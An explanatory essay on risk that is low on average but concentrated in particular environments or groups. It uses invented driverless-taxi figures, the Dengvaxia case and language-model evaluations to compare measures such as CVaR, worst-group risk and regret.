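# AI systems that are safe on average but dangerous in particular places or for particular people

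## Average risk and risk within one environment

An automated system can reduce the total harm an activity causes while making it far more dangerous in one place, in one kind of weather or for one group of people. A driverless taxi service might kill fewer people per mile than human drivers do nationwide, but more than they do on one type of road. A language model might refuse dangerous requests reliably in English but much less so in another language. A single overall figure can look reassuring in both cases.

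The problem matters because companies and regulators often judge such systems by the total harm they cause. According to Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, the industry typically argues for deployment on the grounds that it expects road deaths to fall nationally. In 2017 a German government ethics commission made licensing automated vehicles conditional on "a positive balance of risks", meaning that they cause less harm than human drivers. Koopman, an engineer, and Widen, a legal scholar, consider this condition necessary but not sufficient.

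Machine-learning researchers have also found systems that perform well on average but fail in particular environments. In *Uncovering Surprising Behaviors in Reinforcement Learning via Worst-Case Analysis*, Ruderman, Everett and colleagues studied software agents that learn by trial and reward to find a goal in computer-generated mazes. The agents matched people on average, but a deliberate search found surprisingly simple mazes in which they failed to reach the goal. In *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning*, Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) used a five-by-five grid with one goal square and one square of lava. Agents that performed perfectly on their training grids still walked into the lava on some new ones, and those using the standard algorithm did so even after training on 1,000 grids. The researchers treated running out of time as an acceptable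 failure and walking into lava as a catastrophe, and they counted successes and catastrophes separately.

### The terms

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. In practice, it is the behaviour of one deployed system everywhere it runs, so driving software follows the same policy on a dry motorway and on a flooded lane. An *environment* is a set of circumstances in which the system acts, such as a place, road type, weather condition or language. The *deployment mix* is the share of use that falls in each environment.

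*Local risk* is the expected harm per unit of use (a mile, a trip, a conversation) within one environment. *Average risk* is the expected harm per unit of use over the whole mix. If w₁, w₂ and so on are the shares, which add up to 1, and r₁, r₂ and so on are the local risks, then

average risk = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … = Σ wₑrₑ

The *baseline* is the risk without the system, usually the risk from human drivers or whatever service the system replaces. Each environment has its own baseline too.

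A very high risk in one environment adds little to the average if that environment is a small share of the mix, so the average can hide it. The average depends on both the policy and the mix of environments, so the same software can have different average risks in two cities.

"Catastrophic" here means death or severe irreversible harm to even one person. Lawmakers worried about the most powerful AI models use the word differently. *California SB 53* (2025), AGORA's archived copy of the state's law on large AI developers, limits "catastrophic risk" to certain kinds of incident in which a single event kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A system that killed one person a week on the same stretch of road for years would not meet that threshold, because each death would be a separate incident.

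### An invented example

Suppose that human drivers cause 1 death per 100 million miles on every kind of road. The number is invented but realistic: the American rate was 1.02 in the first half of 2026, according to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities*, a press release from the federal road-safety agency. A new automated system causes 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles on ordinary roads and 20 on flood-prone roads, which make up 1% of the miles. Its average risk is

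0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 20 = 0.198 + 0.200 = 0.398

That is about 60% below the baseline, so the system has a positive balance of risks. But on flood-prone roads it is 20 times as deadly as a human driver. The expected deaths over a billion miles are as follows.

| Invented example | Miles | Deaths with human drivers | Deaths with the new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary roads | 990 million | 9.9 | 1.98 |
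| Flood-prone roads | 10 million | 0.1 | 2.00 |
| All roads | 1 billion | 10 | 3.98 |

Half of the deaths under the system occur on 1% of the miles. The system saves nearly eight lives on ordinary roads and loses nearly two on flood-prone ones, for a net saving of about six.

Early experience would probably not reveal the problem. After its first 100 million miles, the system would have driven only 1 million on flood-prone roads. The expected number of deaths there would be 0.2, and the chance of no deaths would be about four in five. More driving would eventually reveal the danger but would not remove it. In *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2023) distinguish uncertainty about a policy's average value, which shrinks as data accumulate, from the harm that arises because the policy suits some groups and not others, which remains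 however large the sample.

Jia and colleagues study a scoring system that the American military used in Vietnam to rate the security of each region, and which informed air strikes. They give an example with two replacement policies and a population split evenly into groups A and B. The first policy improves outcomes by 4 points for group A and worsens them by 2 for group B. The second improves them by 1 point for everybody. Both have an average gain of 1 point. To distinguish them, Jia and colleagues compute the share of the population whose group can expect to do worse than under the old policy, which is half for the first policy and zero for the second.

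For the invented roads, that share is 1% of miles, and it would still be 1% if the death rate on flood-prone roads were 1.1 instead of 20. The share doesn't measure how much worse the use gets, which is one reason to look also at measures of severity such as conditional value at risk, the average loss in the worst X% of cases.

### Changing the mix

If the system expands into a river delta and flood-prone roads come to make up 5% of its miles, its average risk becomes 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 20 = 1.19. The system is then more dangerous than human drivers overall, even though its software hasn't changed. It breaks even with them at a flood-prone share p of about 4%, where 0.2(1 − p) + 20p = 1. A safety figure measured in one territory is therefore weak evidence of safety in another, unless the mixes of roads are similar or the local risks are known.

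Dengvaxia, the first available dengue vaccine, is a well-documented medical example of the same pattern. It protected people who had already had dengue better than people who had not, and it appeared to put some people who had never had dengue in danger. Deen (2016) explains in *The Dengue Vaccine Dilemma* that the vaccine is suspected of acting like a silent first infection, which would make the first natural infection as severe as a second one tends to be. Advisers to the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended that countries consider the vaccine only where at least 70% of the target age group had already been infected, and advised against it below 50%.

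Wilder-Smith (2018) reports that in a population where 70% of people had previously been infected, vaccination prevented 7 hospital cases among them for every extra case among vaccinated people without a past infection. Where 85% had been infected, it prevented 18. The vaccine is the same in both populations, and nearly all of the improvement comes from the ratio of previously infected to never-infected people, which rises from 2.3 to 5.7.

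The human baseline also varies with the mix of roads, so a human death rate of 1 on every road is a simplification. Motorcycles account for 0.7% of American miles and motorcyclists for 16% of road deaths in 2025, according to TRIP's *Addressing America's Traffic Safety Crisis* (2026). Koopman and Widen note that deaths per mile in Pennsylvania differ about fivefold between the safest and the most dangerous class of road. If human drivers were five times as deadly on flood-prone roads, the invented system would be 4 times as deadly as they are there, not 20. A fair comparison weights the human figures by the miles the system drives in each environment. Koopman and Widen give the example of comparing a new automated car on empty city streets in fair weather with an average driver who also has to cope with snow, twilight and a twelve-year-old vehicle, a comparison the car may win without being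 the better driver.

### Leaving the dangerous roads out

A third option is to use the system on ordinary roads and leave the flood-prone ones to human drivers. If flood-prone roads again make up 1% of miles, the average risk is 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.208, compared with 0.398 for the system everywhere and 1 for human drivers everywhere. No road becomes more dangerous than it was with human drivers. In general, choosing the safer driver in each environment can never give a higher average risk than using either one throughout. Engineers already restrict automated vehicles in this way by specifying an operational design domain, the conditions under which a system is designed to run.

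Whether to accept more deaths among a few people in exchange for fewer deaths overall is therefore a hard choice only when the operator cannot identify the dangerous environment or cannot handle it separately. For example, nobody may know which roads flood, or the water may rise after the trip has begun. The operator may also know which roads flood but have no human driver to take over.

If the operator catches only half of the flood-prone miles, the average still falls from 0.398 to 0.303. Handing a flood-prone mile to a human lowers the death rate on that mile by 19, while handing over an ordinary mile by mistake raises the rate there by 0.8. The operator could therefore hand over nearly 24 ordinary miles for every flood-prone mile caught before the precaution caused more deaths than it prevented. This comparison counts only deaths, though, and a service that turns away 24 harmless trips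 to avoid one dangerous trip may not stay in business.

The dengue programme ran into this difficulty. Deen reports that in 2016 the WHO's advisers did not generally favour testing people before vaccination, because the available tests had limitations and the logistics were hard. In November 2017, a new analysis of the trials by past infection showed an excess of severe dengue among vaccinated people who had never been infected. *Deliberations of the Strategic Advisory Group of Experts on Immunization* describes how the advisers then compared testing each person first with vaccinating everyone in populations where more than 80% had been infected before, and chose testing in April 2018. The WHO now supports the vaccine only for people with laboratory-confirmed past infection. *Dengue Vaccines in a Changing Epidemiological Landscape*, a review, lists the need for a reliable test among the factors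 that still limit the vaccine's use.

### What the risk is concentrated in

Risk can be concentrated on a particular road or in a particular district or city. Dutch regulators of hazardous industry map this local risk directly. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, defines it as the yearly chance of death for an average, unprotected person who never leaves a given spot, and gives a limit of one in a million for homes and schools near a new installation. The limit is per year rather than per mile, but it serves the same purpose of preventing regulators from accepting a high risk in one neighbourhood because the national total is low.

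Risk can be concentrated in a condition, such as rain or poor light, that occurs in many places. It can also be concentrated in a situation, such as an encounter or a manoeuvre, that may last a few seconds and can happen anywhere. heise online's *Study*, a news report on research in *Nature Communications*, gives an example of each. Automated cars generally did better than human-driven ones, but their odds of an accident, fatal or not, were 5.25 times higher at dusk and 1.98 times higher when turning.

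Risk can also be concentrated in particular groups, such as pedestrians, children, wheelchair users or speakers of a given language. Koopman and Widen quote an example from the researcher Goodall in which automated vehicles kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians, which may be unacceptable even though it saves 900 lives overall.

The distinctions affect which remedies are possible. A company can exclude a place from its service area or suspend service in heavy rain, but its taxis still have to make turns and share the street with pedestrians. The categories also overlap, since a flood-prone road is presumably dangerous mainly in wet weather.

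Whether a dangerous place makes any particular person worse off depends on who uses it. Suppose every passenger in the invented example rides 10,000 miles a year and the person killed is always the passenger. If everyone does 1% of their riding on flood-prone roads, each person's yearly risk of death falls from 10 in 100,000 to about 4, and everybody gains. Suppose instead that the 1% of passengers who live along those roads do all the flood-prone riding and ride nowhere else. The other 99% then face a risk of 2 in 100,000, while the residents' risk rises from 10 in 100,000 to 200 in 100,000, or one in 500, which is twice the textbook's rough figure for riding a motorcycle. Average risk and local risk are the same in both cases, so an evaluator who has only per-mile figures cannot tell which one is true.

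### Shared disasters and ordinary unevenness

Concentrated risk is easy to confuse with the risk of one rare disaster that strikes everyone. TU Delft compares a system that has a 1-in-100 chance each year of killing one person with a system that has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of killing 100. Both cause an expected 0.01 deaths a year. The second is more frightening, but if its 100 possible victims all face the same danger, the risk isn't concentrated on any of them.

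Reducing one of these problems can make the other worse. Keeney (1980), in *Equity and Public Risk*, proved that a preference for spreading risk evenly conflicts with an aversion to catastrophes. If one named person in a group of 100 is certain to die and the rest are safe, the toll is exactly one. If each person instead faces an independent 1% chance of death, the expected toll is still one and the risk is perfectly equal, but the probability of two or more deaths is about 26%. Keeney's proof assumes independent risks, and *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* extends it to linked risks. Linked risks are the realistic case for a fleet in which every car runs the same software. Koopman and Widen point out that one defective update could cause a cluster of severe crashes before anyone withdraws it.

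In milder cases, risk is uneven but no place becomes more dangerous than it was. If the invented system caused 0.9 deaths per 100 million miles on flood-prone roads instead of 20, those roads would still be four and a half times as dangerous as the others. Their residents might fairly complain that they had gained least, but they would still be safer than with human drivers, whose rate is 1. Comparing a local risk with the system's average shows whether risk is concentrated, but only a comparison with the local baseline shows whether the system made things worse. The original figure of 20 is about 50 times the system's average and 20 times the human rate on the same roads.

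## Measures that look at the worst cases instead of the average

The danger in the invented example is easy to spot because there are only two kinds of road. A real service runs in thousands of combinations of place, weather and traffic, and an evaluator has to summarize the worst of them in a few numbers. Most measures for doing this come from finance, where investors want to know how much they could lose in a bad month as well as what to expect on average. Some of these measures stop being informative when the loss is a death, which either happens or doesn't.

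### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Let L be the loss in a randomly chosen case, and let a be the *tail fraction*, the share of worst cases under study, such as 5%. *Value at risk* (VaR) is the smallest amount that the loss exceeds in no more than a fraction a of cases:

VaRₐ = the smallest v for which P(L ≤ v) ≥ 1 − a

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss in a chosen worst fraction of cases, such as the worst 5%. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that is exceeded only in that fraction. Suppose a fund loses at most $10 million in 95 months out of 100, and loses $12, $15, $20, $30 and $73 million in the other five. Its VaR for the worst 5% of months is $10 million and its CVaR is $30 million. If the largest loss had been $573 million instead of $73 million, the VaR would be the same, but the CVaR would be $130 million.

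Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, showed how to calculate CVaR without working out VaR first:

CVaRₐ = the minimum over v of { v + (1/a) × E[max(L − v, 0)] }

The expression averages the amount by which losses exceed a threshold v, multiplies that average by 1/a, and adds the result to v. The v that gives the smallest total is the VaR. The formula made CVaR practical because a computer can minimise it efficiently, often by linear programming. Rockafellar and Uryasev assumed for simplicity that losses vary smoothly. A follow-up paper, *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, covers losses that come in jumps, as deaths do.

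*Coherent Measures of Risk* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 1999) sets out four properties that a sensible measure of risk should have. If one system's losses are never larger than another's, its measured risk shouldn't be larger either. Doubling every loss should double the measure, and adding a guaranteed loss should raise it by that amount. The measured risk of two activities together should never exceed the sum of their separate risks.

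VaR lacks the last property. If two depots each have an independent 4% chance of one death in a year, each has a VaR of zero for the worst 5% of years, because 4% is less than 5%. The chance of at least one death at the two together is 7.84%, so their joint VaR is 1. A regulator who added up the depots' separate figures would conclude that there was no risk. CVaR has all four properties. In this example, it is 0.8 for each depot and about 1.03 for the pair.

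### Unlucky trips and dangerous places

"The worst 5% of cases" can mean the single trips that turned out worst, for whatever reason, or the places and conditions where the expected harm is highest.

*Beyond Expected Return*, by Flageat, Lim and Cully, gives an example in which the worst cases are single outcomes. A robot cook makes a superb breakfast on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the other 15%. A second robot makes a plainer breakfast every day, with the same expected quality. Most people would probably choose the second robot, though the average gives them no reason to. The first robot's bad mornings are random and could happen to anyone, whereas on the flood-prone roads the bad outcomes keep happening to people who use the same 1% of miles.

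When the harm is death, a tail of single outcomes contains no more information than the average does. Suppose that a trip ends in death with probability p and is otherwise harmless, so that L is 1 or 0, and that p is smaller than a. Sort all the trips from worst to best and take the worst fraction a. It contains every fatal trip, and harmless trips fill the remaining a − p. Therefore

CVaRₐ over trips = [p × 1 + (a − p) × 0] / a = p/a

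CVaR divides every system's p by the same a, so it ranks systems exactly as the average does. If trips are ten miles long, the invented system kills someone on about 4 trips in 100 million, and human drivers do so on 10. For the worst 5% of trips, both figures are multiplied by 20, to 80 and 200 in 100 million. A different system that caused 0.398 deaths per 100 million miles on every road would also score 80. For any a larger than p, its CVaR is the same as that of the system that is deadly on flood-prone roads.

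Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) proved the equivalent result in *Boosted CVaR Classification* for classifiers, models that put inputs into categories and are either right or wrong. The CVaR of a classifier's errors is its error rate divided by a, up to a maximum of 1. Holland (2024) showed in *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* that the problem extends to VaR and a broad family of other measures that never count a larger loss for less than a smaller one. The model with the fewest errors is optimal under these measures too.

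CVaR is also the average divided by a when harm varies in severity, as long as harmful trips of every severity together make up less than a fraction a of all trips, because the worst fraction a then contains all the harm. Of the two industrial systems compared earlier, one has a 1-in-100 yearly chance of killing one person and the other has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 100. Both have a CVaR of 1 over the worst 1% of years, but over the worst 0.1% the figures are 1 and 10. For road deaths, the tail would have to be smaller than a few trips in 100 million to show such a difference.

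Zhai and colleagues found a way around their own result by choosing between models at random. If five classifiers are each right 90% of the time and no two are wrong on the same input, each has a CVaR of 1 over the worst 10% of inputs, since that tenth consists entirely of errors. If one of the five is picked at random for each input, no input has more than a 1-in-5 chance of an error, and the CVaR falls to 0.2. The average error is still 10%, but it is now spread over half of the inputs instead of a tenth. The method works because it calculates an expected loss for each input before looking for the worst inputs, and measures of safety on the roads need to follow the same order.

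Researchers who test language models often grade harm on a scale, so CVaR can provide information that the average does not, though it may still add little. In *SHARP*, Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026) gave eleven language models 901 socially sensitive prompts, had three models grade the answers for harm, and calculated CVaR over the worst 5% of prompts. They report that models with similar averages can differ more than twofold in the tail, but their overall results include no such pair. Ranking the models by CVaR gives the same order as ranking them by average, except that Gemini 1.5 Pro (average 0.46, CVaR 3.50) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (average 0.45, CVaR 3.78) swap places. The averages also differ proportionally more than the CVaRs, with the worst model scoring nearly 14 times as high as the best on average and about 5 times as high on CVaR.

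Abhishek and colleagues also graded only one answer per model for each prompt, so a high score could come from a dangerous prompt or from an unlucky answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead estimate the probability that a model will answer a given prompt harmfully. This is a local risk, with the prompt as the environment. A single answer gives little information about that probability. When Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6% drew a harmful response when the model answered once, and 74% drew at least one when it answered each request 10,000 times. The number of answers can also change how models rank. Llama-3.1-8B responded harmfully to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers took few answers per request, but to more once they had taken 1,000.

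### Taking the tail over environments

To find concentrated risk, an evaluator first calculates the expected harm in each environment and then looks at the worst environments. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, define a measure of this kind as the highest average risk in any subpopulation that makes up at least a fraction *a* of the whole population. They show that this equals the CVaR of the local risks. *Quantile Risk Control* (2022) credits Williamson and Menon with proposing this use of CVaR as a measure of fairness in 2019.

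For the invented system, the worst 1% of miles are the flood-prone ones, so the CVaR is 20. The worst 5% consist of those miles and another 4% on ordinary roads:

(0.01 × 20 + 0.04 × 0.2) / 0.05 = 4.16

For the worst 10%, the result is (0.01 × 20 + 0.09 × 0.2) / 0.10 = 2.18. The human figure is 1 for any tail fraction, because the human rate is the same on every road. By all three measures, the system is more dangerous than human drivers, although its average rate is lower.

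CVaR is also the highest average risk that can result from changing the deployment mix, if no environment's share grows by more than a factor of 1/a, where a is the tail fraction. This follows from the formula for CVaR in *PAC-Bayesian Bounds on Constrained f-Entropic Risk Measures* (2025). With a 5% tail, the limit is a factor of 20, so flood-prone roads could go from 1% of miles to 20%. The average risk would then be 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 0.2, which is again 4.16. An operator planning to expand into wetter territory can therefore use CVaR as a stress test.

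*Worst-group risk* is simpler. It is the highest local risk on a stated list of groups or environments, regardless of how much use each one gets:

worst-group risk = the maximum of rₑ over the environments e on the list

*Worst-case risk* is the maximum risk over every environment the system could meet, listed or not. The invented system's worst-group risk is 20, but its worst-case risk is unknown and may be far higher, for example at a washed-out bridge in the dark. Ruderman and colleagues tried to get closer to the worst case with their maze search.

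Now suppose that flood-prone roads make up 0.1% of miles instead of 1%, and are just as deadly as before.

| Deaths per 100 million miles (invented) | Human drivers | System, 1% of miles flood-prone | System, 0.1% of miles flood-prone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 1 | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| VaR, worst 5% of miles | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| CVaR, worst 10% of miles | 1 | 2.18 | 0.40 |
| CVaR, worst 5% of miles | 1 | 4.16 | 0.60 |
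| CVaR, worst 1% of miles | 1 | 20 | 2.18 |
| Worst-group risk | 1 | 20 | 20 |

The CVaR for the worst 5% of miles falls to about 0.6, below the human figure, because ordinary miles now make up 98% of the tail. A tail measure can therefore hide a small group just as an average hides a larger one. In a country where people drive a trillion miles a year, 0.1% of those miles is a billion, on which the system would cause 200 deaths and human drivers would cause 10. VaR is even more misleading, because it is 0.2 in both versions, which makes the system look five times as safe as human drivers.

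### How finely to divide the environments

Worst-group risk reveals the danger in both versions, but only because flood-prone roads are listed as a separate group. Suppose the evaluator had instead divided roads into urban and rural, with the flood-prone roads included in a rural group that accounted for 30% of all miles. The rural risk in the original example would be (0.01 × 20 + 0.29 × 0.2) / 0.30 = 0.86, and both groups would appear safer than under human drivers.

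Tests of language models have the same problem. Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) object in *Safety Is Not Universal* that safety evaluations put attacks on many different groups into one category, such as "Identity Hate". They tested 14 models with prompts designed to get past safeguards and found that one model's success rate against the attacks could vary by up to 42% depending on which group was targeted.

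Dividing patients by one characteristic at a time may not be enough either. Li and colleagues examined a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, from patients' genetic, demographic and clinical data. Its errors varied much more among groups defined by both age and race than among groups defined by age alone or race alone. But ten yes-or-no characteristics make 1,024 groups. *Multi-Group Fairness Evaluation via Conditional Value-at-Risk Testing* (Monteiro Paes, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) proves that the data needed to test the worst-off group reliably grow in proportion to the number of groups. For a test based on CVaR, which allows for disparities in a small share of groups, the data needed grow at most roughly with the square root of that number.

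Dividing groups more finely can never lower the worst-group risk, because a group's risk is an average over its parts, and at least one part must be at least as risky as that average. If all the extra danger on flood-prone roads came from the 5% of miles driven when water covered them, the risk on those miles would be nearly 400, rather than 20. An evaluator who wanted to report an alarming risk could therefore keep dividing the groups to find one.

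The finest possible division treats every trip as its own environment and sorts trips by how they ended. The worst-group risk is then one death per trip for any system that has ever killed anybody, which is useless for comparing systems. The CVaR is again p/a. With a single environment that contains everything, CVaR is the average. CVaR therefore ranks systems as the average does at both extremes, and it can reveal concentrated risk only when the division is somewhere in between. In a related point, Li and colleagues note that their measure becomes more conservative as the analyst moves from a single characteristic towards the full details of each case and its outcome.

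It is probably sensible to divide cases only by features that somebody could know in time to act on them. Before a trip begins, a dispatcher can find out the road, the forecast and the hour, but not whether the trip will end in a death. This rule is harder to apply to prompts, because no developer can list every wording. Angell and colleagues found that innocent rewording of a prompt could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude, so two versions of one question may be very different environments.

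Li and colleagues' method reduces the need for a list of groups. The analyst chooses the characteristics, and the method estimates how badly the model performs for the worst combination of them that is large enough to matter. The choice of characteristics still matters, because if nobody recorded which roads flood, calculations on the remaining data are unlikely to single those roads out.

### Choosing the tail fraction

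In the smaller version of the example, the system looks safer than human drivers if the tail is 5% and more dangerous if it is 1%. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer either figure. Rockafellar and Uryasev give 10%, 5% and 1% as the tails commonly considered in finance. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how to train one language model whose caution, expressed as a CVaR level, can be set at each use. It offers no rule for choosing the level in a given deployment, and notes that people usually take it from regulation or try several values. A smaller tail catches smaller groups but leaves less data to estimate from, and *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) warns that estimates in the tail are prone to error.

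Evaluators can make the choice of tail size less arbitrary by basing it on a group they already want to protect. For the warfarin model, Li and colleagues suggest using the size of the smallest racial group among patients aged 50 or over, which was 5% of the data. The resulting figure also covers every other group of similar size, including groups nobody has identified.

Li and colleagues also propose the reverse calculation, in which the evaluator sets the highest acceptable risk and finds the smallest tail fraction at which the system still meets it. If the limit is human drivers' rate of 1, the fraction for the invented system is about 25%, meaning that any set of roads with at least a quarter of the miles is, on average, no deadlier than under human drivers. If flood-prone roads make up 0.1% of miles, the fraction is about 2.5%. These figures are easier to argue about than a CVaR of 4.16,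 since people can ask whether a group with 2% of the miles should have a guarantee too. The evaluator still has to defend the limit, but for driving, the human rate is an obvious candidate.

Another option is to stop weighting groups by how much use they get. Monteiro Paes and colleagues let the auditor choose the weights, which may be equal for every group. With equal weights, flood-prone and ordinary roads would each count for half, and the CVaR for the worst 5% would be 20 no matter how few miles were flood-prone. But each group's weight would then depend on how many groups are listed. An operator who split ordinary roads into 99 types would push the weight of flood-prone roads back down to 1%.

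### The price of caution

Judging a system only by its risk to the worst-off group can cause more deaths than it prevents. In the smaller version of the example, worst-group risk is 20 for the system and 1 for human drivers, so human drivers would be chosen. Over a billion miles, keeping the system off every road would prevent 0.19 expected deaths on the flood-prone roads but cause about 8 more on the others. Judging by worst-case risk is even more cautious. A child can run out in front of any car too late for it to stop, so no driver can meet that standard, and it gives no reason to choose one driver over another.

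The trade-off is smaller when the system can improve where it is weak. Sagawa and Hashimoto (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, trained models to do as well as possible for the worst-off group on a list, instead of on average. This failed at first because large networks can fit their training data perfectly, so the training loss vanished for every group even though the models still did badly on new data from some groups. Adding stronger regularisation, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, raised accuracy for the worst-off group by 10 to 40 percentage points on one language task and two image tasks, while average accuracy stayed high. These tasks involved classifying text and pictures, so they are only modest evidence about driving, but they show that training can protect the worst-off group without much loss to everyone else.

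When there really is a trade-off, the evaluator can combine the two kinds of measure. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) includes a formula that mixes the average of the groups' risks with a CVaR over them:

combined risk = (1 − k) × average risk + k × CVaRₐ

Here k is a number between 0 and 1. For the original system and a tail of 5%, the combined risk is 0.398 + 3.762k. This reaches the human figure of 1 when k is 0.16, so an evaluator who gives the tail less weight than that will prefer the system. The formula doesn't settle how much extra weight people on dangerous roads should have, but it lets evaluators state their disagreement as a difference in k, such as 0.05 versus 0.5.

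### Places that are dangerous under any driver

All the measures so far can make a system look bad simply because it operates somewhere dangerous. Suppose human drivers cause 15 deaths per 100 million miles on a mountain pass and the system causes 14, while in a quiet suburb human drivers cause 0.1 and the system causes 3. Worst-group risk singles out the pass, where the system is slightly safer than human drivers. But the suburb is where attention is needed, because the system is 30 times as deadly as human drivers there.

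*Regret*, an idea from decision theory, corrects for this by subtracting the lowest risk that anyone can achieve in the same environment. If rₑ is the system's risk in environment e and bₑ is the best achievable risk there, then

maximum regret = the maximum over e of (rₑ − bₑ)

If the only choices are the system and human drivers, the system's regret is zero on the pass and 2.9 in the suburb. In the original example, its maximum regret is 19, on the flood-prone roads. Using human drivers everywhere has a maximum regret of 0.8, on the ordinary roads, where the system would do better. Using the system on ordinary roads and human drivers on flood-prone ones has a regret of zero. The system's regret is also zero when the child runs out too late, because the best achievable risk in that situation is no lower than the system's.

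The difficult part of measuring regret is deciding what is achievable. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) reports that when 34 language models were tested on a set of clinical questions, the dangerous errors clustered in a small number of questions. On each of the 15 worst questions, more than half of the models made a high-risk error, and all 34 answered the worst one incorrectly. If regret is measured by wrong answers against the best of the other models, every model's regret on that question is zero. But a patient would care about the comparison with a doctor who knows the answer, and by that comparison every model's regret is as large as it can be.

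Widening the comparison has a drawback too, because adding an option that nobody would choose can reverse a ranking. Suppose system A causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles on ordinary roads and 3 on flood-prone ones, while system B causes 2.2 on ordinary roads and 1 on flood-prone ones. Between these two, A's maximum regret is 2 and B's is 1.7, so B ranks first. Now add system C, which causes 0.1 deaths on ordinary roads and 30 on flood-prone ones. C is far too dangerous to use everywhere, but it lowers the best achievable death rate on ordinary roads from 0.5 to 0.1. B's regret there rises to 2.1, while A's maximum stays at 2, so A now ranks first.

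An evaluator can prevent such reversals by fixing the comparison in advance, for instance to human drivers alone. Regret is then the extra risk over the local baseline. The drawback is that a system that is slightly safer than human drivers everywhere will have zero regret, even if a rival on the market would kill half as many people. The mountain pass can also be dangerous when regret there is zero. It has 14 deaths per 100 million miles even with the better of the two drivers, so it may need a crash barrier or a lower speed limit more than different software.

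## Finding the environments where a system fails

Worst-group risk and CVaR both require a death rate for each environment. The most direct way to get one is to let the system drive its normal mix of trips and count the deaths in each environment. This works for common environments, but a danger confined to 1% of the miles takes an enormous amount of driving to detect.

### How much driving a random test needs

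If deaths occur independently at a constant rate of r per mile, the number of deaths in m miles follows a *Poisson distribution*, the standard model for counts of rare events. The expected number is rm, and the chance of no deaths is e^(−rm). For a 95% chance of at least one death, the chance of none has to fall to 5%:

e^(−rm) = 0.05, so rm = ln 20 ≈ 3

The test therefore has to continue until the expected number of deaths is three. On flood-prone roads the invented system causes 20 deaths per 100 million miles, so this takes 15 million miles on those roads. They make up 1% of the fleet's miles, so the fleet has to drive 1.5 billion miles. By then the system will have killed about six people, about three of them on flood-prone roads.

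A single death there wouldn't prove much, because human drivers, at 1 death per 100 million miles, would have a 14% chance of causing at least one in the same 15 million miles. They would have only a 1% chance of causing two or more, so two deaths would be hard to dismiss as chance. However, the system has a one-in-five chance of causing fewer than two.

It takes even longer to show that a road is safe. Suppose the system has caused no deaths on flood-prone roads, and the evaluator wants 95% confidence that its death rate there is below the human one. This takes 300 million miles on those roads, or 30 billion miles across the fleet, because a system with the human rate would still have a 5% chance of causing no deaths over that distance. Kalra and Paddock (2016) concluded in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, that demonstrating reliability by test driving would take millions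 and perhaps billions of miles. One of their figures, reported in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, is that demonstrating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles takes 275 million failure-free miles, which is three divided by the rate. That figure is for a territory as a whole, and each environment that needs its own guarantee requires about as many miles again.

A safe system can also fail such a test by bad luck. If the system caused only 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles on flood-prone roads, it would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 300 million miles. An evaluator who decides in advance to allow one death needs about 474 million miles, but the safe system's chance of passing rises from 55% to 75%. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) proposes a method of this kind for zero to ten fatal crashes. It criticises earlier models from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo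 for using the normal distribution, which is inaccurate for such low counts.

Language models can be tested much faster than cars, but the same arithmetic applies. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* that near-perfect benchmark scores can hide large differences in reliability. A model that is right 99.9% of the time has a 37% chance of a perfect score on 1,000 questions, which would make it look the same as a model that is right 99.999% of the time. Showing that a model reaches the higher figure takes about 300,000 answers without an error, and an evaluator who wants to show this for every language needs that many answers in each.

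### Testing more where the danger may be

In *stratified testing*, the evaluator divides the territory into environments, decides how many test miles each one gets, and weights the results by each environment's share of deployment. Testing only on flood-prone roads gives a 95% chance of seeing a death within 15 million total miles, instead of 1.5 billion. Showing that the roads are safe still takes 300 million miles. A 15-million-mile test on public roads would also kill about three people, which is a strong reason to use closed tracks or simulators.

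An evaluator who wants the most accurate estimate of average risk should give each environment test miles in proportion to wₑ√rₑ, its share of use times the square root of its local risk. In the example, flood-prone roads would get about 9% of the miles, and the test would need about 40% fewer miles than random driving for the same accuracy. Splitting the miles equally between the two kinds of road estimates average risk no more accurately than random driving, because ordinary roads get too few miles. But it provides 50 times as much data about flood-prone roads, so it suits an evaluator who is looking for concentrated risk.

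The square-root rule also requires knowing the local risks, which the test is supposed to measure. In *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles*, Arief, Glynn and Zhao (2018) deal with this by updating the plan after every test. They grouped 329 routes into 16 clusters and the day into eight three-hour periods, which made 128 environments. Among the environments whose estimated risk is low enough, their method chooses the one where a test is expected to be most informative. Riskier environments become eligible as the estimates improve. In an experiment with a month of recorded driving, the method reached the required accuracy after 100 deployments, compared with 564 for random choice.

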